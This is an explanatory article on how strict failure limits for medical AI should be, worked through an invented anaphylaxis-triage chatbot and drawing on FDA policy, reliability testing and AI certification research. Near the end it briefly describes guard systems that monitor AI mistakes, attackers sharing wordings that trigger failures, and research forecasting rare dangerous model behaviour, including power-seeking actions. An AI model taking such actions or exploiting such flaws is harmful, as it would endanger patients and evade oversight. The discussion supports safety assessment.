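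The FDA has set no common error rate for the pilot. It suggests that each company propose its own performance goals, a statistical plan, and a plan for reducing risks and reporting problems. The agency states in its list of participants, *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), that it hasn't yet evaluated whether the devices are effective for the uses in the pilot. Critics object that the companies are largely defining their own safety boundaries, according to Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026), a short item on a health technology website.

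SonderMind's app shows why those boundaries matter. MedTech Dive reported that it is not for people who are suicidal, manic or psychotic, or who have post-traumatic stress disorder. But a person with moderate depression can become suicidal after starting to use an app. The risk then depends on how reliably the app or a clinician notices the change, so a maximum rate for missing such changes would be useful.

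Apart from the pilot, the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device by the time the government spokesperson wrote to MedTech Dive. However, Innolitics says that an UpDoc product the FDA cleared in December 2025 uses a language model to talk to patients. Innolitics also says the product's decisions follow a fixed protocol, which may be why the FDA doesn't count it as a generative AI device.

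A UK commission on regulating AI in healthcare has also proposed authorizing products in stages, rather than making a single decision before they go on sale.

### Responses to the FDA's proposals

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the discussion paper, and their advice varied widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

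The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which represents businesses, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It argues that without such criteria, two companies could describe similar products differently and reviewers would have no common standard. It also warns against sharp boundaries on the grid, because makers might design products to fall just inside an easier category without making them safer. These criteria would determine which products get the most scrutiny but would not limit how many mistakes a product may make.

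The Chamber also dislikes testing for "competency". It would rather have makers show how well a device does each of its intended tasks, such as gathering a patient's history or recognizing when to send someone to hospital. This objection is reasonable, because a doctor who passes an exam probably has many abilities the exam doesn't cover, while an AI system can do very well on exam questions and still fail at something most doctors find easy. Task-by-task results would also let the FDA set different limits for different errors, as it did for glucose monitors.

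Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she was pleased by the FDA's attention to monitoring devices after they go on sale, because she thinks current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for making sure their products keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". Groups representing healthcare providers have asked the FDA to make developers responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). A hospital sees only its own patients, so it could use a device for years without seeing an error that the developer could find by pooling records from every hospital.

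## What would the injector figure mean for an AI system?

For an AI system, one failure in 100,000 could be a very strict limit or a loose one, depending on what counts as a failure and how many people use the system.

Suppose a public health service runs a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms. It gets a million messages a day, and 1,000 of them describe anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. The chatbot has to recognize these messages and tell the senders to get emergency care. For simplicity, assume that none of the other messages describes an emergency.

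If the chatbot misses one emergency in 100,000, it misses one every 100 days. At one in 10,000, it misses one every ten days.

If the service instead applies the figure to all messages, the chatbot must handle 99.999% of them correctly, so it can get ten wrong every day. If all ten are emergencies, it misses 1% of the people with anaphylaxis, which is 1,000 times as many as when the figure applies only to emergencies. A chatbot that told everyone to stay at home would still be right about 99.9% of messages.

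### False alarms

A limit on missed emergencies isn't enough, because the chatbot could meet it by sending everyone to an emergency department. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* raises this problem with its own test. Half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that always recommended it would have scored 50%. On the chatbot's messages, the same program would be right 0.1% of the time and send 999,000 people a day to hospital unnecessarily.

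Those trips can hurt other patients. Over-triage, or sending people to more urgent care than they need, diverts scarce resources and can worsen crowding in emergency departments, which is associated with worse outcomes, according to *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. The service therefore needs a second limit, on the share of non-emergency messages that the chatbot wrongly treats as emergencies.

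With the same underlying model, making the chatbot more cautious usually means fewer misses but more false alarms. Suppose the service can choose between two settings:

| Setting | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious | 1 in 100,000, or one every 100 days | 1% of other messages, or 9,990 a day |
| Less cautious | 1 in 10,000, or one every ten days | 0.1% of other messages, or 999 a day |

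Over 100 days, the more cautious setting prevents nine misses and causes about 900,000 extra false alarms, or 100,000 for each miss it prevents. That's probably a bad trade if every false alarm means a trip to hospital, but it may be a good one if the chatbot only asks one more question. The service has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each missed emergency it prevents, and it can't get that number from the injector figure.

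People who answer medical phone lines face the same trade-off. In *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, nurses gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 3.7% of calls, compared with 7.3% for general practitioners, but the nurses gave overly urgent advice about twice as often as the general practitioners did.

Dami, Enggist and colleagues (2022), in *Underuse of Epinephrine for the Treatment of Anaphylaxis in the Prehospital Setting*, argue that emergency dispatchers should lean towards overtreatment, because an unnecessary adrenaline injection seldom does serious harm. They note that the best dispatch centers may reach a false positive rate of 20% when coaching callers through CPR, but then provide coaching for almost every cardiac arrest. To use this figure, the service would need to know what the 20% is a percentage of. The chatbot would raise 250 false alarms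 a day if 20% of its alarms were false, but nearly 200,000 if it raised an alarm for 20% of the people who weren't having an emergency.

The service could ease the trade-off by using the more cautious setting and having nurses phone back everyone the chatbot flags. But nurses can miss emergencies too. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* found potential under-triage in 1.7% of patients at the second step of a similar system in England. If nurses wrongly downgraded the same share of the chatbot's 1,000 emergencies a day, they would miss 17 of them daily, and the chatbot's own misses, at one every 100 days, would add almost nothing to the total.

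### What would have to match

The chatbot differs from an injector in six respects. If it resembled one in all six, the service could use the injector figure with some confidence.

| What has to match | Emergency injector | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of failure | The patient doesn't get the drug as intended | It misses an emergency or raises a false alarm |
| Unit of exposure | One injection | One emergency, message or conversation |
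| Harm per failure | A patient in danger goes without the drug | A patient in danger may wait before getting help |
| Chance of recovery | Often none | The sender may write again or call an ambulance anyway |
| Comparator | Other injectors | A nurse, a web search or nobody |
| Number of uses | One per injector | 1,000 emergencies a day for one system |

Failure is harder to define for an AI system than for an injector. An engineer can measure how much drug an injector delivers, but two reasonable people can disagree about whether a chatbot's reply was urgent enough.

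*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool from OpenAI, on 60 written cases, with 16 variations of each. Four of the cases were clear emergencies involving asthma or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In 33 of the 64 responses to these cases, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. It made no such mistake in 128 responses to textbook emergencies, including anaphylaxis.

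The test made ChatGPT Health pick one of four options. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the basic versions of the same four emergencies to six other AI models. With the original format, the models under-triaged 17% of the time. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's voice and let the models answer freely. But in every free-text answer counted as under-triage, the model had recommended same-day care, which the graders scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to get more urgent care depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report.

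The format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment with an asthma case the team had written, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all 25 times when it had to choose a letter and passed all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

The service would have to make the same kind of decision. Suppose someone with anaphylaxis gets the reply "Call an ambulance if your throat feels tight". If their throat does feel tight, the advice may work. Counting such replies as failures could make the chatbot's failure rate many times higher, so the difference between 99.99% and 99.999% would mean little until the service had decided whether to count them.

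The service would also have to decide whether to count vague messages, such as one that says only "I feel strange after dinner". Leaving them out would be analogous to the FDA's exclusion of user error from the injector figure, but it would make the chatbot look safer than it is. An injector can't do anything about a user who holds it the wrong way round, while a chatbot can ask what the person ate and whether they can breathe.

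### From malfunction to harm

Even with an agreed definition, a failure rate doesn't tell the service how many people will get hurt. The FDA's *Factors to Consider Regarding Benefit-Risk in Medical Device Product Availability* (2016) deals with devices that are already on sale and turn out to have a problem. The agency breaks the likelihood of harm into three parts: how likely the device is to have a problem, how likely a patient is to be harmed, and how many patients are exposed. It doesn't give a formula, but multiplying the three gives an estimate:

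chance of failure × chance that a failure causes harm × number of people exposed = expected number of people harmed

The chatbot handles 365,000 emergencies a year. Suppose that one in 100 of the people whose emergencies it misses dies as a result. If it misses one emergency in 100,000, there would be an average of 0.0365 deaths a year, or about one every 27 years, compared with about one every 2.7 years if it misses one in 10,000.

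The one in 100 is a guess, and the service would struggle to replace it with a measurement. Dami and colleagues cite US studies in which 0.25% to 0.33% of people who reached a hospital or emergency department with anaphylaxis died. People whom a chatbot tells to wait might die at a higher rate, since delayed adrenaline increases the risk of death, but many of them would call an ambulance anyway once their symptoms got worse.

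An FDA example shows how much the middle part of the chain matters. A coated implant reduced blood clots by more than 80%, and no comparable treatment existed. Three of 3,000 implants malfunctioned, causing some blood loss but no serious injuries. The agency described the likelihood of the risk as low, although one malfunction in 1,000 is 100 times the rate it recommends for injectors.

Far more people could be exposed than in the invented case. More than 40 million people a day reportedly ask ChatGPT for health advice, according to Medical Brief's *ChatGPT Health fails to ID emergencies*. If each sent one message a day, and one message in 1,000 described an emergency, a chatbot that missed one emergency in 100,000 would miss one every two and a half days.

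A bigger audience isn't in itself a reason for a lower failure rate, because the chatbot would also help 40 times as many people. But it makes improvements cheaper per person, because improving a chatbot costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion, while a better spring adds to the cost of every injector. A standard that is too expensive for injectors could therefore be worth paying for in a widely used AI system.

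When everyone uses one system, many failures can also happen at once. Suppose a faulty update makes the chatbot miss every emergency for an hour. It would miss about 42 people, as many as it would miss in 11 years at a steady failure rate of one in 100,000. The FDA also considers how long patients are exposed to a problem before someone fixes it, and whether anyone can detect the problem before use. A service that adopted the injector figure would need a separate limit on how many emergencies the chatbot could miss before somebody noticed and switched it off.

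### Limits in other industries

People who want strict limits for AI often point to aviation or nuclear power, where accepted failure rates can be numerically lower or higher than the injector figure. The aviation figure below comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), and the nuclear one from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists the limits in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The table shows the strictest of the standard's four safety levels. The last column converts each limit to a yearly risk, assuming that an aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year and that a patient or a rarely used system has one emergency a year.

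| Field | Failure | Limit | Yearly risk at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | The aircraft can't continue safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour | 1 in 330,000 per aircraft |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 per reactor |
| IEC 61508, rarely used system | The system doesn't work when needed | 1 in 10,000 per demand | 1 in 10,000 per system |
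| IEC 61508, frequently or constantly used system | A dangerous failure | 1 in 100 million per hour | 1 in 11,000 per system |
| Emergency injector | The patient doesn't get the drug as intended | 1 in 100,000 per injection | 1 in 100,000 per patient |

The two IEC 61508 limits belong to the same safety level and allow almost the same risk over a year, even though one has four more zeros than the other. The aviation limit is only about 11 times stricter than the nuclear one when both are expressed per hour. It looks 100,000 times stricter because the nuclear limit is expressed per year, and a year has 8,760 hours.

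The yearly column doesn't show which industry is strictest either. A damaged reactor could endanger a whole region, a plane crash could kill hundreds of people, and a failed injection affects one patient. Koessler and colleagues define a risk threshold by both the likelihood and severity of harm, and the column covers only likelihood.

Whether the chatbot meets the IEC 61508 limits depends on whether its failures are counted per demand or per hour. It misses one in 100,000 emergencies, which is a tenth of the strictest per-demand limit. But it gets about 42 emergencies an hour, so it misses about 0.0004 an hour, roughly 40 times the loosest hourly limit. If it lost 99% of its users, it would meet that hourly limit without becoming any more accurate.

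Another problem with borrowing the aviation figure is that, according to Pai (2025) in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, engineers apply such numbers to the hardware in conventional aircraft, not the software. For software, the industry relies on rules about the development process, as medical device makers do. But Pai expects regulators to require numerical targets for machine learning.

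### Second chances and long tasks

Pai works out such a target for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing plane approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in 12 camera images, and the system raises an alert if the network finds it in at least six. The system may miss no more than one sign in 5,000. That limit allows the network to miss the sign in one image out of ten. If the errors are independent, the system will then miss about one sign in 20,000.

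Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, starts from the same level of aviation safety, one failure in 1,000 hours. If a system processes ten images a second and any wrong answer counts as a failure, it has to be right about 99.999997% of the time. Pai's network needs to be right only 90% of the time because only the images of a sign matter, and the other images of that sign can make up for a mistake.

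This works only if the errors are independent. If fog made the network miss the sign in all 12 images, the extra images wouldn't help. Similarly, someone who gets bad advice from the chatbot may write again a few minutes later, but the chatbot may well make the same mistake. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma case in 15 of 16 variations when the message described only symptoms and history.

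Long tasks have the opposite problem, because one error can spoil the result. Suppose that after each emergency, the service's AI system goes through the patient's medical records, works out what caused the reaction and updates the list of drugs to avoid. If this takes 1,000 steps and every step has to be right, the chance of success is the reliability of one step raised to the power of 1,000.

| Reliability per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 10,000 steps |
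|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99.99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.999% | 99% | 90% |

A system that met the injector figure at every step of a 1,000-step task would still get the records of about one patient in 100 wrong, or about one in ten if the task took 10,000 steps. For the whole 1,000-step task to be 99.999% reliable, each step could fail no more than once in 100 million attempts.

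These figures apply only if errors are independent and go uncorrected. If the system caught and fixed nine out of ten of its own mistakes, its success rate over 10,000 steps would rise from 90% to 99%. It would also rise to 99% if the same number of mistakes came in bunches of ten, because fewer tasks would contain any. For a long task, it therefore makes more sense to limit failed tasks than failed steps.

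### Comparison with people

The nurses and doctors who do the chatbot's job today are far less than 99.999% reliable. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* describes a review that found telephone triage to be safe for 97% of all patients but only 89% of those with urgent problems. At the 89% rate, people would handle 110 of the chatbot's 1,000 daily emergencies unsafely. *Factors associated with undertriage in patients* reports other estimates of under-triage by phone, which range from 0.04% to 10%, partly because researchers define it differently.

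People seem to struggle with anaphylaxis too. Dami and colleagues listened to calls to a Swiss dispatch center and found 372 in which the patient probably had anaphylaxis and had not yet had adrenaline. The dispatchers suggested using an injector in 141. One was available in only 45 cases, and 16 patients got an injection after the dispatcher suggested it. The researchers reviewed only calls labeled as an allergy, so they couldn't tell how many cases the dispatchers had missed completely. *Triage Grading and Correct Diagnosis Are Critical for the Emergency Treatment* reports that doctors in children's emergency departments seldom diagnosed anaphylaxis and often avoided adrenaline.

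AI models make mistakes at rates roughly similar to the nurses'. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. We can't tell from these figures whether the nurses or the models are better, because they didn't see the same patients.

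Suppose, though, that the service's chatbot misses 2% of emergencies, or 20 a day, and that nurses would mishandle 110 a day. If the service waits for a chatbot that misses only one in 100,000, 90 more people will get bad advice each day it waits. This is the case for accepting an AI system that is better than the alternative. It fits the FDA's approach to faulty devices, which includes asking whether patients are better off with the device or without it.

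But the alternative may be no advice at all, rather than a nurse. Suppose that without the chatbot, 900 of the 1,000 people would call an ambulance and the other 100 would wait at home. If everyone follows the chatbot's advice, 980 now get help instead of 900. But if 995 would have called an ambulance anyway, the same chatbot leaves 15 more people without help. The chatbot does good only if its miss rate is lower than the share of people who would otherwise have waited, so the service can't set an acceptable miss rate without some idea of what people would do without it.

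There are also good reasons to ask for better-than-human performance. Lohn notes that the diversity of human operators makes them less likely to all fail in the same way, a protection that copies of one AI model don't have. The chatbot may also do worse with real patients than in tests. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to compare AI risks with an appropriate base case and to leave a margin of safety for such uncertainty. If the service closes its phone line because the chatbot is slightly better, patients will have no nurse to go back to when an update makes the chatbot worse.

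These are reasons to set the limit below the human error rate and to limit mass failures separately, but they don't justify a limit as low as one in 100,000. The FDA chose that figure for injectors partly because manufacturers could already meet it. If the best available chatbot misses a few percent of emergencies, the same figure would keep it off the market and leave patients with what they have now. The service could instead require, say, half the nurses' miss rate at launch and lower the limit as models improve, much as ISO lowered its limits for heart valves.

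## Could testing show that an AI system meets such a figure?

Testing could show with 95% confidence that the health service's chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in 100,000, but only if the chatbot handles 299,572 real emergencies without a miss. At 1,000 emergencies a day, that takes 300 days. The service must also judge every reply correctly and keep the chatbot unchanged throughout the test.

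Running the chatbot on 300 million messages is easy, but finding the emergencies among them is harder. Someone who spent ten seconds on each message would need about 460 working years to read them all. Judging the replies to the emergencies, at five minutes each, would take one clinician another 14 years.

Reliability researchers have seen the same shift with ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. More of the doubt now concerns whether engineers can trust the test equipment and the method of judging answers.

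### Cases drawn from real use

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the emergencies the chatbot will meet. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) argues that the usual test sets for image recognition are not random samples. Their makers choose some categories and fill each one with pictures they can easily find, often through a search engine. Adding more pictures doesn't help if the same kinds are still missing. Image classifiers have done much worse on new test sets, even when researchers collected the pictures in the same way as before.

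When the limit is one missed emergency in 100,000, even a small gap in what the test covers matters. Suppose one emergency in 1,000 comes from a parent writing about a baby, the test includes no such messages, and the chatbot misses one in ten of them. Even if it catches every other emergency, its true miss rate is one in 10,000, ten times the limit.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions instead of relying on its accuracy. But they allow an exception for a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays don't change much from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample, though only for that hospital. The health service is similarly in a better position than most testers, because it can draw cases from its own traffic. The chatbot's result likewise might not hold in another country.

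A random sample of 299,572 emergencies gives the same confidence whether people could write a billion different messages or a trillion trillion, so the variety of possible messages isn't a problem in itself.

### Reliable labels

Since nobody can read 300 million messages, the service would probably use a filter, perhaps another AI model, to pick out likely emergencies. If the filter overlooks the same vague messages as the chatbot, the test won't count those failures. Hospital records would help, because the service could find people treated for anaphylaxis and look up what they had asked the chatbot, but it would still miss people who recovered at home.

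The clinicians who judge the replies will make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark one good reply in 1,000 as a miss, a perfect chatbot will appear to miss about 300 emergencies. A second clinician could check each apparent miss, but that wouldn't reveal real misses that the first clinician marked as correct.

### Independent errors

A trained model that no longer learns gives the same response whenever it gets the same input, as Pai points out. Like the infusion pump's software, it therefore has a failure rate that depends on which inputs arrive. Pai defines the rate this way:

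probability of failure = sum of the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong

Many chatbots vary their replies, so sending the same message again can reveal something new. But some messages will still be much more likely than others to produce a mistake.

The zero-failure formula also assumes that the result of one test doesn't affect the chance of failure in the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that this assumption can make assessments extremely optimistic. If the results are dependent, software whose failure rate is far too high can still be very likely to get through a long test without failing.

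Suppose a recurring fault makes the chatbot miss every emergency on one day every three years. Its average miss rate is about one in 1,100, roughly 90 times the limit. But a 300-day test has a 73% chance of not including that day, in which case the chatbot would pass. To address this, Salako and Zhao include the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation, which gives a more cautious bound. They illustrate the method with a safety system for a nuclear power plant.

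### Updates and attackers

An AI service rarely stays the same for 300 days. *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers keep releasing new versions, and that a model can also "age" quickly when the world changes. For example, a model that judges the mood of social media posts may get worse as slang changes.

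If the service updates its chatbot every month, each version handles only about 30,000 emergencies. That is enough to show a miss rate below one in 10,000, but not below one in 100,000. The service could run each new version on the emergencies it has already labeled, which would take far less time. But a new version may ask the patient a different question, and the old records don't contain the answer.

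The test also assumes that nobody is trying to make the chatbot fail. A flaw that affects one message in ten million hardly matters if people only trigger it by accident. But if somebody finds the wording that triggers it and shares it online, the failures could quickly become common, and the old test result would no longer apply.

### The argument against testing for very rare failures

Long before chatbots, engineers debated whether testing could establish such figures for ordinary software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed, so waiting for one failure would take more than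 a million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Fixing bugs during the test doesn't make it practical, because the common bugs turn up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli took data from six programs and assumed that each would keep improving at the rate seen so far. On that assumption, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

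Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They asked what someone with no prior opinion of a program should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is:

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 300 days without a miss, the chatbot would have a 91% chance of going another 30 days without one, but only a 50% chance of going another 300.

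These arguments rule out using testing to establish a figure like aviation's. To show that the chatbot misses fewer than one emergency in a billion, the service would need about three billion emergencies, or 8,200 years of traffic. But Butler and Finelli were writing about failure rates below one in ten million per hour. A chatbot that gets 42 emergencies an hour and misses one in 100,000 fails at about 4,000 times that rate.

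They also make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. In their example, testing a system that gets one input a month might take 16 days instead of many lifetimes. They add that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it, which is also a problem in testing the chatbot.

In a 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever setting a fixed limit on the failure rates that testing can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. The lowest rate testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence they can collect and how much they can spend.

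### Evidence from elsewhere

A service that can't run the full test could add other evidence, such as the developer's record. If a method of building software has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. The record is even weaker evidence for AI, because a "success" would be an earlier chatbot that had met the figure, and somebody would first have had to show that it did.

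Bayesian methods, which start from a prior belief and update it with test results, can combine such a record with a test. But a short test hardly changes the prior belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an assessor who wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000 hours must more or less believe the claim already. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) considers a collection of Bayesian problems and uses the one that gives the lowest probability of running without failure in future. This protects against choosing a convenient prior belief, but it doesn't make up for a lack of evidence.

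The service could also gather evidence while the chatbot is in use. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that society might openly decide to accept more risk at the start of a system's life and set a less strict requirement for that period. The chatbot could start with a limit of one in 10,000, which takes 30 days of traffic to demonstrate, and have to meet the stricter limit after 300 days. If it missed one in 10,000, about 30 people would get bad advice over the 300 days. Nurses could prevent this by answering the messages themselves during the test and keeping the chatbot's replies hidden.

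### Guards and shared failures

Another reply is to require less reliability from the AI itself. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that critical systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones, and that everyday methods of checking software don't scale up to provide it. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, they argue that nobody currently understands the inside of an AI model well enough to show that it will almost never fail, so engineers should assume that it will fail and surround it with simpler systems, or "guards", that catch its mistakes.

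Suppose the chatbot misses one emergency in 100, and a guard that scans every message for danger signs misses one in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same emergency once in 100,000. The service could test the chatbot on about 300 emergencies and the guard on about 3,000, instead of testing the pair on 300,000.

But the errors probably aren't independent. A message like "I feel strange after dinner" is hard for both the chatbot and the guard. If the chatbot misses one emergency in 100 and the guard lets through one in ten of those, the pair misses one in 1,000, which is 100 times the limit. To show that the guard lets through fewer than one in 1,000 of the chatbot's misses, the service would need to test it on about 3,000 of them. Collecting that many would take about 300,000 emergencies, as many as testing the pair directly.

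Experiments with ordinary software have found the same kind of dependence. Butler and Finelli describe one in which researchers obtained 27 separately written versions of a program and ran them on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07% of the inputs, but the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers never spoke.

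A second copy of the chatbot would be an even worse guard than a separately written program, because it has the same training and so the same blind spots. A different AI model may do better, but it can learn the same mistakes if its developer trains it on similar text.

A guard that lets through a tenth of the chatbot's misses is still worth having, because it prevents the rest. But Bloomfield and Rushby admit that some guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard has to detect other cars, and a health chatbot's guard has to recognize that "my lips feel huge" may mean anaphylaxis.

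### Levy and Perl's certification proposal

Injector makers avoid having to fire 300,000 injectors by measuring how close each injector they test comes to failing. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose something similar for AI. They argue that laws such as the EU's AI Act require high-risk systems to be safe without saying how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

Levy and Perl propose a test with two stages. First, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. They treat this as a value judgment, like setting a speed limit, and want the authority to make it publicly before anyone tests the system. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the authority's maximum. After a significant update, the system has to pass again.

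The separation is sensible because it stops a developer from choosing a limit after seeing the results, and the tester doesn't need access to the model's internals. Whether the approach works depends on the second stage, for which Levy and Perl use two existing methods, RoMA and gRoMA.

Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed the first method for networks that sort images into categories. It has four steps:

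1. Take an image and make many copies, each with small random changes.
2. Run every copy through the network and record its highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply a mathematical transformation called Box-Cox and check again. If that fails too, stop without a result.
4. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate how often the confidence in a wrong answer would exceed a chosen threshold.

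In one example with 10,000 altered copies, the average confidence in the leading wrong answer was 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The threshold was 60%, about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. RoMA therefore estimated that the network would confidently misclassify about 4% of altered copies.

RoMA's calculation assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images Levy and Katz tested gave normally distributed scores at first. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result for 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. Even when the scores pass the check for normality, a claim of one failure in 100,000 depends on the far end of the curve, where a sample of 1,000 scores usually has no data. Injector makers face the same problem, but unlike RoMA's formula, their tolerance intervals allow for sampling error.

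### From one image to a whole system

RoMA's result covers only small alterations to one image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended it by averaging the scores of 100 images in each category, such as airplanes or cats. The averages ranged from 99.52% to 99.91%. They are this high partly because gRoMA leaves out any image that the network gets wrong when unaltered. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was only 93.7%.

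gRoMA bounds the error in the average using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. Levy and colleagues allowed an error of five percentage points, 5,000 times a failure rate of one in 100,000. They also assumed that each score would stay within five standard deviations of the average. Without that assumption, scores could range from 0 to 100%, and the inequality would guarantee only that the chance of overstating the average by more than five points is below 61%.

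For a margin of error m and 95% confidence, the number of samples needed is:

n = ln(20) ÷ (2 × m²)

With a margin of one in 100,000, n is about 15 billion emergencies, which the service would need 41,000 years to collect. That is 50,000 times as many emergencies as the zero-failure test requires, because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any failure rate and doesn't give a tighter bound when failures are rare. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. gRoMA can use other formulas, but a formula that needs fewer cases would still need them to be representative.

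Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with a car's automatic emergency brake. The authority sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours and divides it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The developer then alters images of pedestrians to imitate these problems and runs gRoMA.

The case study illustrates the procedure but contains no measurements, so it doesn't show that a braking system could pass. It also compares a limit on failures per hour with a failure rate per altered image. If the camera took ten images a second and an error on any image counted as a failure, the hourly limit would amount to about one failure in 36 trillion images.

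### How well the method has worked

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with a method that calculates the exact failure rate. On six small artificial networks, the results differed by at most one percentage point. That is accurate enough for those networks, which failed on between 11% and 95% of altered inputs, but an error of one point is 1,000 times the injector figure. In one case RoMA made a network look safer than it was, estimating a failure rate of 9.6% when the true rate was 10.6%.

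The researchers also tried both methods on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, which have only about 300 neurons. RoMA finished in under 16 minutes, but the exact method hadn't finished after 24 hours, so they had no exact results to compare with RoMA's.

Their language tests used two versions of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model that is tiny by today's standards, to classify sentences as positive or negative. When the researchers replaced words with similar ones, the better version kept the right answer about 97% of the time, and its scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences. When they introduced typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate of 94.44% was still close to the true figure of 94.61%, which they calculated by trying every possible single-letter change.

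Levy and Perl accept that RoMA can't give a formal guarantee in such cases. They suggest testing every possible input, which is impractical for large models, or choosing a narrower range of inputs for which the scores do follow a bell curve. For the chatbot, that might mean testing it on synonyms instead of typing errors. But someone whose throat is closing is likely to make typing errors, so a certificate that excludes those errors would be of little use.

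Another reason the method fits chatbots poorly is that it relies on measuring a network's confidence in the wrong answer. This is possible when the network chooses between "positive" and "negative", but a chatbot can give bad advice in countless different sentences. Levy and Perl also warn that random changes may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified.

### Forecasting rare behavior

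*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures near misses in a way that does suit chatbots. A chatbot can answer the same message differently each time, so every message has some probability of producing a dangerous reply, though that probability may be far too small to notice in an ordinary test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probability in a set of messages rises predictably as the set grows. They used this pattern to forecast behavior across up to 1,000 times as many messages as they had tested, including helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power.

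Suppose that, in a sample of 30 emergency messages, the one most likely to produce dangerous advice does so once in a billion replies, and that in a sample of 300, the worst does so once in a million. If the trend continues, the worst of 300,000 might do so almost every time. The service would get this estimate by testing 300 emergency messages instead of 300,000.

This kind of forecast is a good way to find out that a chatbot will become dangerous when more people use it. It's less convincing as proof that a chatbot is safe, because the trend has to continue beyond the data and later messages have to resemble the earlier ones. A kind of emergency that wasn't among the first 300 could make the forecast wrong.

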